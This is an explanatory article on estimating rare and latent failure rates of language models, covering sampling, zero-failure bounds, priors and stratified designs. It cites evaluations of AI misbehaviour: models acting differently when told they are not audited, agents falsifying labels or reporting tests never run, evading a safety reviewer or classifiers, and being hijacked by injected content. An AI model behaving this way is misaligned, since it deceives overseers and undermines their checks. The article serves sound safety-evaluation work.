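# Estimating Rare and Latent Failure Rates of Language Models from Sampled Outputs

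## What a failure rate of a language model is

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models, as are agents that run code or manage files. A model's failure rate is the probability that an answer, or a whole run of an agent, has some unwanted property, such as containing instructions for making a weapon or deleting a customer's data without permission. Developers estimate such rates before a release to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to focus repairs and human oversight. They usually give the model a set of test prompts and count the failures among its answers.

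Counting works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A failure can therefore be far too rare to turn up in the test and still happen daily after release.

### One prompt, many answers

A language model's failure rate reflects randomness in both the inputs the model receives and the output it samples for each one. Randomness in the output is less familiar, because most computer programs give the same output for the same input.

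A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next position. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, the probability of a complete answer y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is then a product:

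P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Given the same prompt, a model that has opened thousands of answers in a row with a refusal can therefore open the next one with "Sure", and every later token depends on that opening.

Developers can change the probabilities used to draw each token. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens and values above 1 spread it out, but at any positive temperature every token keeps a nonzero probability. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens entirely. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95.

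A single answer per prompt is a poor guide to what a language model produces over many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five safety-trained open models received 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any of the trick wordings known as jailbreaks. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the rise may come from errors by the program that labelled the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, that alone would mark about 63% of the requests as having received a harmful answer.

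Safety training tends to make failures rare. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later training moves those outputs into the low-probability tail of the distribution.

### What a rate depends on

A figure such as 0.1% has no meaning until someone has fixed what counts as a failure, over which inputs, and under which settings.

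A failure event is a precisely defined yes-or-no property of a rollout, which is one complete sampled answer or agent run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. None of the calls has to be wrong on its own, so the event is a property of the whole run.

Small changes in the definition can change the rate a lot. When Jones and colleagues studied whether a model would reveal how to make chlorine gas, they used three measures: the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, the probability of a telltale keyword at its position in that sentence, and the share of sampled answers that contained the keyword anywhere. The first takes little compute but leaves out every paraphrase of the instructions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference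 via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts gibberish as a failure as well as harmful answers, which is reasonable for a study of reliability but would inflate an estimate of misuse.

A judge, which can be a person, a program or a model, then applies the definition to decide whether an output counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, insist on distinguishing the judge from the criteria it stands in for. A sample yields only the judge's verdicts, but people want to draw conclusions about the criteria. In the StrongREJECT experiment, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues treated scores of 0.75 and above as harmful, which made that cutoff part of the working definition of harm.

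The input distribution is the population of prompts or conversations that testers sample from and that the estimate applies to. All 313 StrongREJECT requests ask for something harmful, so a failure rate measured on them does not estimate the rate over ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and they note that this assumption can fail when adversaries adapt their queries to the model.

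The last component is the configuration, which includes the decoding settings (temperature, top-k and top-p) and other settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation). Chouldechova and colleagues treat all of these as part of the system under test. A tester may not know them. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to temperature 1.0, and several frontier models now reject any other value, but the companies do not disclose the settings of their chat products. A rate measured through the programming interface may therefore differ from the rate in the chat product.

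### Query risk and the measures built on it

With those things fixed, the basic quantity is the query risk p(x), the probability that a single prompt x yields a failure when the software samples the model's answer. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. Three other measures follow from it.

- The average failure rate, E[p(x)], is the query risk averaged over the input distribution, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs.
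- The worst-query risk is the largest query risk among a given number of prompts, max p(xᵢ).
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, 1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)). Each answer is free of failure with probability 1 − p(xᵢ); multiplying these gives the chance that all n answers are clean.

The multiplication assumes that the draws are independent. Broadwater makes the same assumption but treats it as an approximation, because server faults or other shared conditions could make several answers go wrong together.

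An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose two models answer questions about a painkiller, and a failure is recommending more than the safe dose. Four prompts make up all the traffic, and the zeros are exact to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Prompt | Share of traffic | Query risk, Model A | Query risk, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose for an adult | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
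| Time to leave between doses | 30% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Dose for a child, weight in kilograms | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Dose for a child, weight in pounds | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| **Average failure rate** | | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| **Worst-query risk over the four** | | **0.1%** | **100%** |
| **Aggregate risk, each answered once** | | **0.4%** | **100%** |

The two models have the same average failure rate but fail in different ways. Model A gives a dangerous dose to one user in a thousand, regardless of who they are. Model B gives one to every parent who states a child's weight in pounds, and a developer who knew about this pattern could fix it in an afternoon.

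The example also separates the two sources of chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise, which comes from the questions that happen to be in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from the answers that happen to be drawn, and joins them by the law of total variance. If F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the law reads:

Var(F) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

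The first term is the spread between prompts, and the second is the spread between answers to the same prompt. The first term is zero for Model A, and the second is zero for Model B. Sampling the same prompts repeatedly reduces the error from the second term but not the error from the first.

The chance of seeing at least one failure also depends on whether a user sends many prompts or one prompt many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the success probability of an attack vary from prompt to prompt and derives separate formulas for new prompts and for repeated attempts on one prompt. In the painkiller example, 1,000 messages drawn at random from the traffic have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure with either model. If someone picks one of those messages at random and sends it 1,000 times, the chance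 stays at 63% for Model A but falls to 0.1% for Model B, because the message is almost certainly one on which Model B never fails.

Real models can be nearly as uneven as Model B. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times without adversarial intent, and estimated the query risk of every version. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the risk with Llama-3.1-8B at about 1.3 in 10 million for the original wording and 28% for the most harmful rewording. The first estimate comes from an indirect method and is too small to confirm with the 10,000 direct samples they used as a check elsewhere. The second is easy to check, and direct sampling of the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner. Query risk is defined for an exact wording, so a rate for "the question" in general is an average over the ways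 people might word it.

Temperature can change the failure rates of individual prompts without changing the average much. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures and found that the average failure rate on a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the spread of rates across prompts changed greatly. Under greedy decoding, a prompt fails either every time or never, so an average of 20% means that a fifth of the prompts always fail. At a higher temperature, the same average can come from many prompts that each fail occasionally.

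### Failure rates at deployment scale

The expected number of failures is the number of messages times the average failure rate. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. At roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million gives about 2,500 failures a day, and one in a billion gives two or three. The volume has probably grown since. Chatterji and colleagues counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and a year later OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). People also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

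The failure rate in this calculation has to be the rate over all messages. If a failure occurs only on a topic that accounts for one message in 10,000, and the model fails on 1% of those messages, the overall rate is one in a million. A test on that topic alone would give a rate of 1%, and multiplying 1% by all 2.5 billion messages would overstate the daily count by a factor of 10,000.

The expected number of failures is also different from the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output, which makes one harmful output a day on average. The aggregate risk for a day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some days have more than one failure and others have none. Multiplying risk by volume approximates the aggregate risk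 well only while the product is well below one.

By contrast, a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would usually miss a failure rate of one in a million. About 999 out of every 1,000 such tests would contain no failures. Confidence bounds give the failure rates that a test with no failures can still rule out.

### Rare and latent failures

Every failure discussed so far has a positive probability under the inputs and settings in the sample, and it is rare if that probability is small. Enough rollouts will produce it, but running that many can take too much compute.

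A latent failure is one that the model is disposed to produce under some condition, but whose frequency can't be measured in the sampled setting because the sample doesn't contain that condition. Suppose Model B can fail when a weight is in pounds, and a hospital tests it on its own records, which give every weight in kilograms. The hospital will find no failures, however many answers it samples. The average failure rate is the sum of each prompt's share times its query risk, so a prompt with a share of zero adds nothing even if the model fails on it every time. The input feature or circumstance that turns a latent failure into an actual one is called its trigger, which in this example is a weight in pounds.

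Whether a failure is rare or latent depends on both the model and the setting. Model B's overdose is latent in the hospital's test but rare in the traffic shown in the table, where one message in a thousand triggers it. Decoding can also change whether a failure is latent, since a harmful answer that greedy decoding never selects may appear regularly at temperature 1.0.

The trigger can also be a cue about whether the model is being observed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compares prompts that present the model as under observation with prompts stating that its answers "will never be audited", and reports that the difference in risk is often much larger among the less likely answers than in the most likely one. A greedy test might therefore find no difference between the two wordings. A test that used only the first wording would not measure the risk under the second, whatever the temperature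 or sample size. A model that can recognise a test might also behave differently without being told anything about audits.

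## What a sample with few or no failures shows

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is direct sampling, which means drawing n rollouts from the unaltered model, counting the k that fail, and taking k/n. This estimates the average failure rate if the rollouts are single answers to n prompts drawn at random from the input distribution, or one prompt's query risk if they are all answers to that prompt. The same formulas apply in both cases, as long as the rollouts are independent and the judge labels them correctly. Neither condition always holds, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns about the independence assumption.

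### The cost of measuring a rare failure

If each rollout fails with probability p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The estimate k/n therefore has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). An error of 0.01 percentage points hardly matters for a rate of 5% but makes an estimate of 0.001% worthless, so for rare failures the useful figure is the standard error divided by p:

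relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the sample contains. A hundred failures give a relative standard error of about 10%, whether they occur in 10,000 rollouts or 100 million. Getting a hundred failures takes about 100/p rollouts.

Seeing a single failure takes fewer rollouts. All n rollouts are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

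| True failure rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Rollouts for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100 million |

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes software for evaluating speaker-recognition systems, recommends Doddington's Rule of 30, which is to collect at least 30 errors before trusting an error rate. Thirty errors give a relative standard error of 18%, so a 90% confidence interval extends about 30% above and below the estimate.

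Collecting even 30 failures can require a very large sample. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and wanted to know whether the training had made insecure code rarer. Two thousand rollouts from each model typically contained no failures. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total to show that the trained model failed less often than the original.

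### What zero failures rule out

When every rollout is clean, k/n is zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it. The resulting interval, from zero to zero, would express complete certainty, which no finite sample can justify. *SignalCount* (2026), on a service that estimates how many records in a database match a description, derives a better answer by calculating which rates would make a clean sample implausible. At a rate of 1%, for example, only about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000 draws would be clean, so such a sample makes that rate very hard to believe.

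The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample still has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *SignalCount* uses the version for 90% confidence, in which the constant is 2.3 instead of 3. The rule has long been used in medicine, for example to estimate how high the risk of a new operation could be when it has had no complications yet. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned doctors in 1983 that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

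Suppose a developer samples 3,000 rollouts and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the model goes on to answer a billion queries from the same distribution, a rate of 0.1% would produce about a million failures. A rate of 0.01% fits the test result better, since about 74% of 3,000-rollout samples would be clean at that rate. It would still produce about 100,000 failures.

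The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one test in 20 would find no failures. Saying that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1% would also require assumptions about how plausible different rates were before the test.

Engineers use the same calculation to plan tests in advance. They choose a tolerable rate ε, run log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) trials, and accept the system if none fails. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as well-established practice in mechanical and electrical engineering. The test is demanding, because a system only slightly better than the target usually fails. In an example from *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a target of 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, and a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A system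 has a 95% chance of passing only if its true rate is about 1/58 of the target or lower.

The bound also applies only to whatever was sampled n times, and a single prompt is often sampled just a few times. Five answers to one prompt with no failures rule out only a query risk above 45%. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how much a test with five answers per prompt misses. They gave 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two open models, sampling 5 answers per prompt in the first run and 150 in a separate second run.

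| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed within 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The shallow run had more than 28,000 answers from each model, which was enough to estimate the average failure rate well but not enough to show reliably which prompts could fail. Some of the extra prompts may reflect labelling mistakes, since the automated judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 answers, and 150 answers give a judge many chances to label one a failure by mistake.

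### Exact intervals for small counts

With a handful of failures, the textbook interval of k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors performs badly. Two failures in 3,000 rollouts give 0.07% ± 0.09%, which includes negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations of small language-model evaluations in which such intervals contained the true value less often than they should, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) notes that even with a large sample, the interval's actual coverage can fall well below its stated confidence if failures are rare enough.

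The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of the approximation. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of k or more is 2.5%. When k = 0, the lower limit is zero. The method is cautious because its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more.

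| Failures in 3,000 rollouts | Observed rate | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.008% to 0.24% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.05% to 0.39% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0.68% to 1.4% |

The upper limit for zero failures is 0.12% here, while the rule of three gives 0.1%. They differ because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error probability equally between its two ends, while the rule of three puts all of it at the upper end. A report should therefore specify which one it uses.

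When a sample contains one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is more than 200 times the lower limit. A single alarming transcript therefore proves that the failure can happen but gives very little information about how often it does.

### Bayesian estimates depend on the prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate p was before the test, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior, with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), is convenient because the posterior is also a Beta distribution. After k failures in n rollouts, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act like counts of failures and clean rollouts from an earlier test. A 95% credible interval computed from the posterior contains the failure rate with 95% probability if the prior is right.

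With no failures, the prior does a lot of the work. Here are four priors applied to the same 3,000 clean rollouts.

| Prior | What it assumes | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | All rates equally likely | 0.033% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | More weight near 0% and 100% (the Jeffreys prior) | 0.017% | 0.064% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | A 25% chance that the rate is below one in a million | 0.003% | 0.019% |
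| Beta(1, 9,999) | Roughly the first prior plus 10,000 earlier clean rollouts | 0.008% | 0.023% |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of five and the means by a factor of ten. If the test had found 30 failures, the first three priors would have given means between 1.00% and 1.03%. The fourth would still have given 0.24%, because its imagined earlier rollouts carry as much weight as real ones.

An informative prior can be reasonable, for example when a developer has 10,000 clean rollouts from the previous version of a model and good reason to think the new version is no worse. But the low bound then depends on that judgment, and the 3,000 new rollouts provide only a weak check on it.

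### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less than the old one, which takes far more data than bounding either rate. A standard formula gives the number of rollouts needed from each model:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models fail at the same rate, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For rates of 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, the formula gives about 470,000 rollouts from each model, which would produce about 47 failures from one and 24 from the other on average. In general, detecting that a small rate has halved takes about 47/p rollouts per model, where p is the higher rate.

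Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model, compares it with the older Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 2,800 attempts to hijack each model while it operated a computer. Two succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic calls the difference indistinguishable from noise. If the models were equally robust, seven successes would still split at least this unevenly 45% of the time.

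OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a clearer result from a larger sample. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) and Sol 73 (0.135%). If both models had the same underlying flag rate, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons, so the drop in flags is very unlikely to be a sampling accident.

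### Retesting and stopping early

The rule of three assumes that the sample did not influence the model. This is false when a team tests a model, patches the failures it finds, and tests again on the same prompts.

Suppose 1% of prompts fail every time, each for an unrelated reason. A team tests 3,000 prompts, finds about 30 failures, and patches only those. When the team retests the same 3,000 prompts, none fail, and the rule of three appears to bound the failure rate at 0.1%, but nearly 1% of real traffic still fails. A better patch that also fixed the other failures would have produced the same retest result, so the team needs fresh prompts to tell the two patches apart.

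Tuning can have the same effect without anyone patching individual answers. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers systems whose developers have already adjusted them to pass the test. Similarly, Anthropic notes that a model can do well against a fixed collection of known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. Building a test after training avoids some of this problem. OpenAI did so for two of its Astra evaluations, including one on whether the model tries to get around a safety reviewer that has just blocked one of its commands.

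Even with fresh samples, a team that keeps testing until it sees no failures may get that result by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 3,000 rollouts. If the team makes ten changes that don't affect the failure rate and draws a new sample of 3,000 after each, the chance that at least one sample has no failures rises to about 40%.

Stopping when the result looks good causes the same problem within a single test. If a team restarts its count after every failure and stops once it has 3,000 clean rollouts in a row, any model that sometimes succeeds will eventually reach that count. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this takes about 19,000 rollouts on average, including about 19 failures that don't appear in the final 3,000. A team can avoid this by fixing the sample size or the stopping rule beforehand and reporting every rollout.

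### Failure types not yet seen

A model that shows none of the known failures may still fail in a new way. The Good–Turing estimate addresses how likely that is. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, reporting on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the problem arose in codebreaking.

The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws, estimates the probability that the next draw will be of a type not yet seen. Any draw in the sample, had it come last, would have been of a new type only if no other draw shared its type. The share of draws whose type appears only once therefore estimates how often a new draw will be of a new type.

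Suppose 10,000 runs of a coding agent contain 20 failures. In nine the agent overwrote a file, in six it reported tests it had never run, and in two it emailed the wrong person. A leaked password, a deleted backup and an unauthorised purchase each occurred once. The estimated probability that the next run fails in a new way is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The estimated probability that the next failure is of a new type is 3/20, or 15%.

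*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives an example with real answers from an open-weight model, which was asked "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. The answers had six distinct meanings, three of which occurred only once, so the estimated probability of an unseen meaning is 3/15, or 20%. The example sets the true probability at 21%.

The estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover new kinds of failure that appear because users have changed. It also depends on how evaluators sort failures into types. If each of the nine overwritten files counted as its own type, the estimate would rise from 0.03% to 0.12%.

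The estimate's error can be large compared with a low rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate after N draws is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true value. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is about 5 percentage points, far more than the estimate of 0.03%. The guarantee covers every possible distribution and the typical error is smaller, but three one-offs are still too few for a reliable estimate.

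With no failures, there are no one-offs, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is as uninformative as k/n. *STADS* (2018) avoids this problem in software testing by counting the paths that inputs take through the code instead of counting crashes. A program called a fuzzer feeds random inputs to the software, and the tester records each input's path. If a new bug can appear only on a new path, the Good–Turing estimate for new paths is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a new bug. A tester could sort agent runs by the sequence of tools they use, but the link between new sequences and new failures is weaker, because an agent can do something harmful with a familiar sequence.

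*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a test did include but too seldom to support a conclusion.

### Near-zero rates in published evaluations

Reichherzer and colleagues collected three examples of developers measuring rare failures by direct sampling. OpenAI's o1 system card reported that a monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. In a study of anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from pursuing hidden goals, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini misgraded nothing in 2,800 rollouts. The GPT-6 Astra system card reported no attempts to get around the safety reviewer.

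The table shows the range of failure rates consistent with the counts in these and similar results, assuming independent rollouts and correct labels. Rows with no failures have a one-sided 95% upper bound, and the others have a Clopper–Pearson interval.

| Evaluation | Reported in | Result | Supported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, answers flagged as deceptive | Reichherzer and colleagues | about 170 of 100,000 | 0.15% to 0.20% |
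| o4-mini after anti-scheming training, misgrading | Reichherzer and colleagues | 0 of 2,800 | below 0.11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, flags for acting on a broader misaligned plan | OpenAI | 0 of 54,218 | below 0.006% |
| GPT-6 Astra, falsified data labels | OpenAI | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| The same task, with the harm of false labels explained | OpenAI | 0 of 20,000 | below 0.015% |
| GPT-6 Astra, out-of-scope attacks when told to stay offline | OpenAI | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |
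| Claude Fable 5.1, hijacked while coding, older attacker | Anthropic | 0 of 369 | below 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hijacked while coding, stronger attacker | Anthropic | 0 of 2,826 | below 0.11% |

The table omits the safety-reviewer result because OpenAI reports it only in percentages, without the number of rollouts. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of cases. Showing that Astra's rate is lower would take about 1,000 rollouts without such an exploit. A "0.0%" reported without a count might not even mean zero failures, since one failure in 2,500 rollouts also rounds to 0.0%.

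Each bound holds only for the population sampled. The two rows for Fable 5.1 cover only the requests the model answered itself. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter had diverted most of the others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With those included, the older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and the stronger one in 56.87%. An extra safeguard that inspects the results of tool calls for hijacking attempts cut these rates to 2.05% and 12.80%, still well above the bounds in the table.

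The bound on a failure rate can change by a factor of ten depending on what counts as one trial. In Anthropic's test of browser use, an attacker made 10 attempts in each of 110 environments, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. Treating the attempts as 1,100 independent trials gives a bound of 0.27%. If attempts in the same environment nearly always succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to 110 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 2.7%.

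OpenAI added a caution to its card six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Apollo Research, which ran the data-label tests, did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Apollo had only three days and the model's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested.

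Monitoring real use produces larger samples, but the published figures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in less than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company, but it does not give the number of completions, so there could have been a few incidents or thousands. Anthropic also says that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test investigations, and considers this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

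## Choosing which inputs and outputs to sample

Direct sampling uses nearly all its labels on rollouts that had almost no chance of failing. A developer who has some idea where failures occur can sample there more often and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Needing fewer labels matters most when labeling a rollout takes more resources than generating it, for example when an expert has to read each answer.

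### Stratified sampling

A stratum is a subgroup of inputs or outputs that testers sample separately. Strata can be topics, languages or bands of a score from an automatic classifier. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the whole, and k_h of the n_h rollouts labelled in it fail, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h, where p̂_h = k_h/n_h

Each stratum counts by its share of the whole, however many labels it received, so a tester can oversample a risky stratum without inflating the estimate. If the rollouts in each stratum are an independent random sample, the variance is

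Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

For a fixed total number of labels, a rule called Neyman allocation makes this variance as small as possible:

n_h ∝ W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h))

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows how to apply the rule one label at a time. Adding a label to a stratum that already has n_h labels lowers the variance by W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/(n_h(n_h + 1)). Giving each new label to the stratum with the largest reduction produces the best split. If labels cost more in some strata than in others, the rule divides each n_h by the square root of that stratum's cost per label.

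Suppose an automatic screen flags 1% of a model's rollouts. Of the flagged rollouts, 5% are failures, compared with 0.01% of the unflagged ones. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%. The table compares ways to allocate 10,000 labels.

| Design | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Failures found, on average | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no strata | about 100 | about 9,900 | 6 | 41% |
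| Strata in proportion to size | 100 | 9,900 | 6 | 40% |
| Half to each stratum | 5,000 | 5,000 | 251 | 24% |
| Neyman allocation | 1,800 | 8,200 | 91 | 20% |
| Nearly all to the flagged stratum | 9,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 52% |

Neyman allocation assigns 82% of the labels to the unflagged pool, where failures are rare, because that pool is 99 times larger. Failures are 500 times more common among flagged rollouts, but a flagged rollout is only about 22 times as likely to be labeled, because the chance of being labeled scales roughly with the square root of the failure rate. The variance is about a quarter of that from a random sample of the same size, so a random sample would need 41,000 labels to be as precise.

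The design in the last row finds 75 times as many failures as a random sample but estimates the rate less precisely. It would suit a team that wants examples of failures to study, but not one that wants to know the rate.

Labelling only flagged rollouts would be worse still. The estimate would settle at 0.05% however many labels the team collected, because it would miss the failures that were not flagged, about a sixth of the total. The team could not work out the size of this gap from the labelled data. The same problem arises when people review only the alerts from a monitoring system.

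Tracking strata separately can also reveal a problem that an overall average hides. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a drop in quality that affects only one stratum and that a cheap automatic judge can't detect. A monitor that pooled all the strata never detected the drop, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the items, whereas one that tracked each stratum separately detected it with the same number of checks.

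### A large stratum with no failures

With Neyman allocation, the 8,200 unflagged labels contain 0.8 failures on average, and 44% of the time they contain none. When they contain none, the estimate is about 0.05%, and the variance formula assigns the unflagged stratum zero variance because it uses observed rates in place of true ones. The usual 95% interval, 0.04% to 0.06%, then reflects only uncertainty about the flagged stratum.

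A cautious alternative is to find an upper limit for each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share, and add the results. With two strata, 97.5% confidence in each limit gives at least 95% confidence in the sum. If 90 of the 1,800 flagged rollouts fail, their limit is 6.1%, which adds 0.061 percentage points to the overall bound. If none of the 8,200 unflagged rollouts fail, their limit is 3.7/8,200, or 0.045%, and nearly all of that is added to the bound, bringing it to about 0.106%. The unflagged stratum accounts for four fifths of the distance between the estimate and the bound.

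Labelling more flagged rollouts would barely lower the upper bound. Even if the team labelled all of them, the bound could not fall much below 0.05% + 3/8,200, or about 0.09%. If the team labelled only 1,000 unflagged rollouts and found no failures, the bound would be above 0.4%. For comparison, a plain random sample of 10,000 with six failures has an upper bound of 0.12%. Stratifying cuts the variance by a factor of four in this example but hardly improves the upper bound, because the bound depends on how many failures the screen misses, and the team can measure that only by labelling unflagged rollouts.

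### Two-phase sampling

Developers often can't screen all their traffic, let alone label it. In two-phase sampling, they draw a large first sample and run a cheap screen on all of it. The screen's result then sets the probability πᵢ that rollout i gets a careful label. If the first sample has N rollouts, S is the set that gets labels, and Fᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is

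p̂ = (1/N) Σ_{i∈S} Fᵢ/πᵢ

A labelled failure that had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten, which on average makes up for the nine similar failures that nobody labelled. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the screen is poor, as long as every rollout has some chance of selection and the labels are correct.

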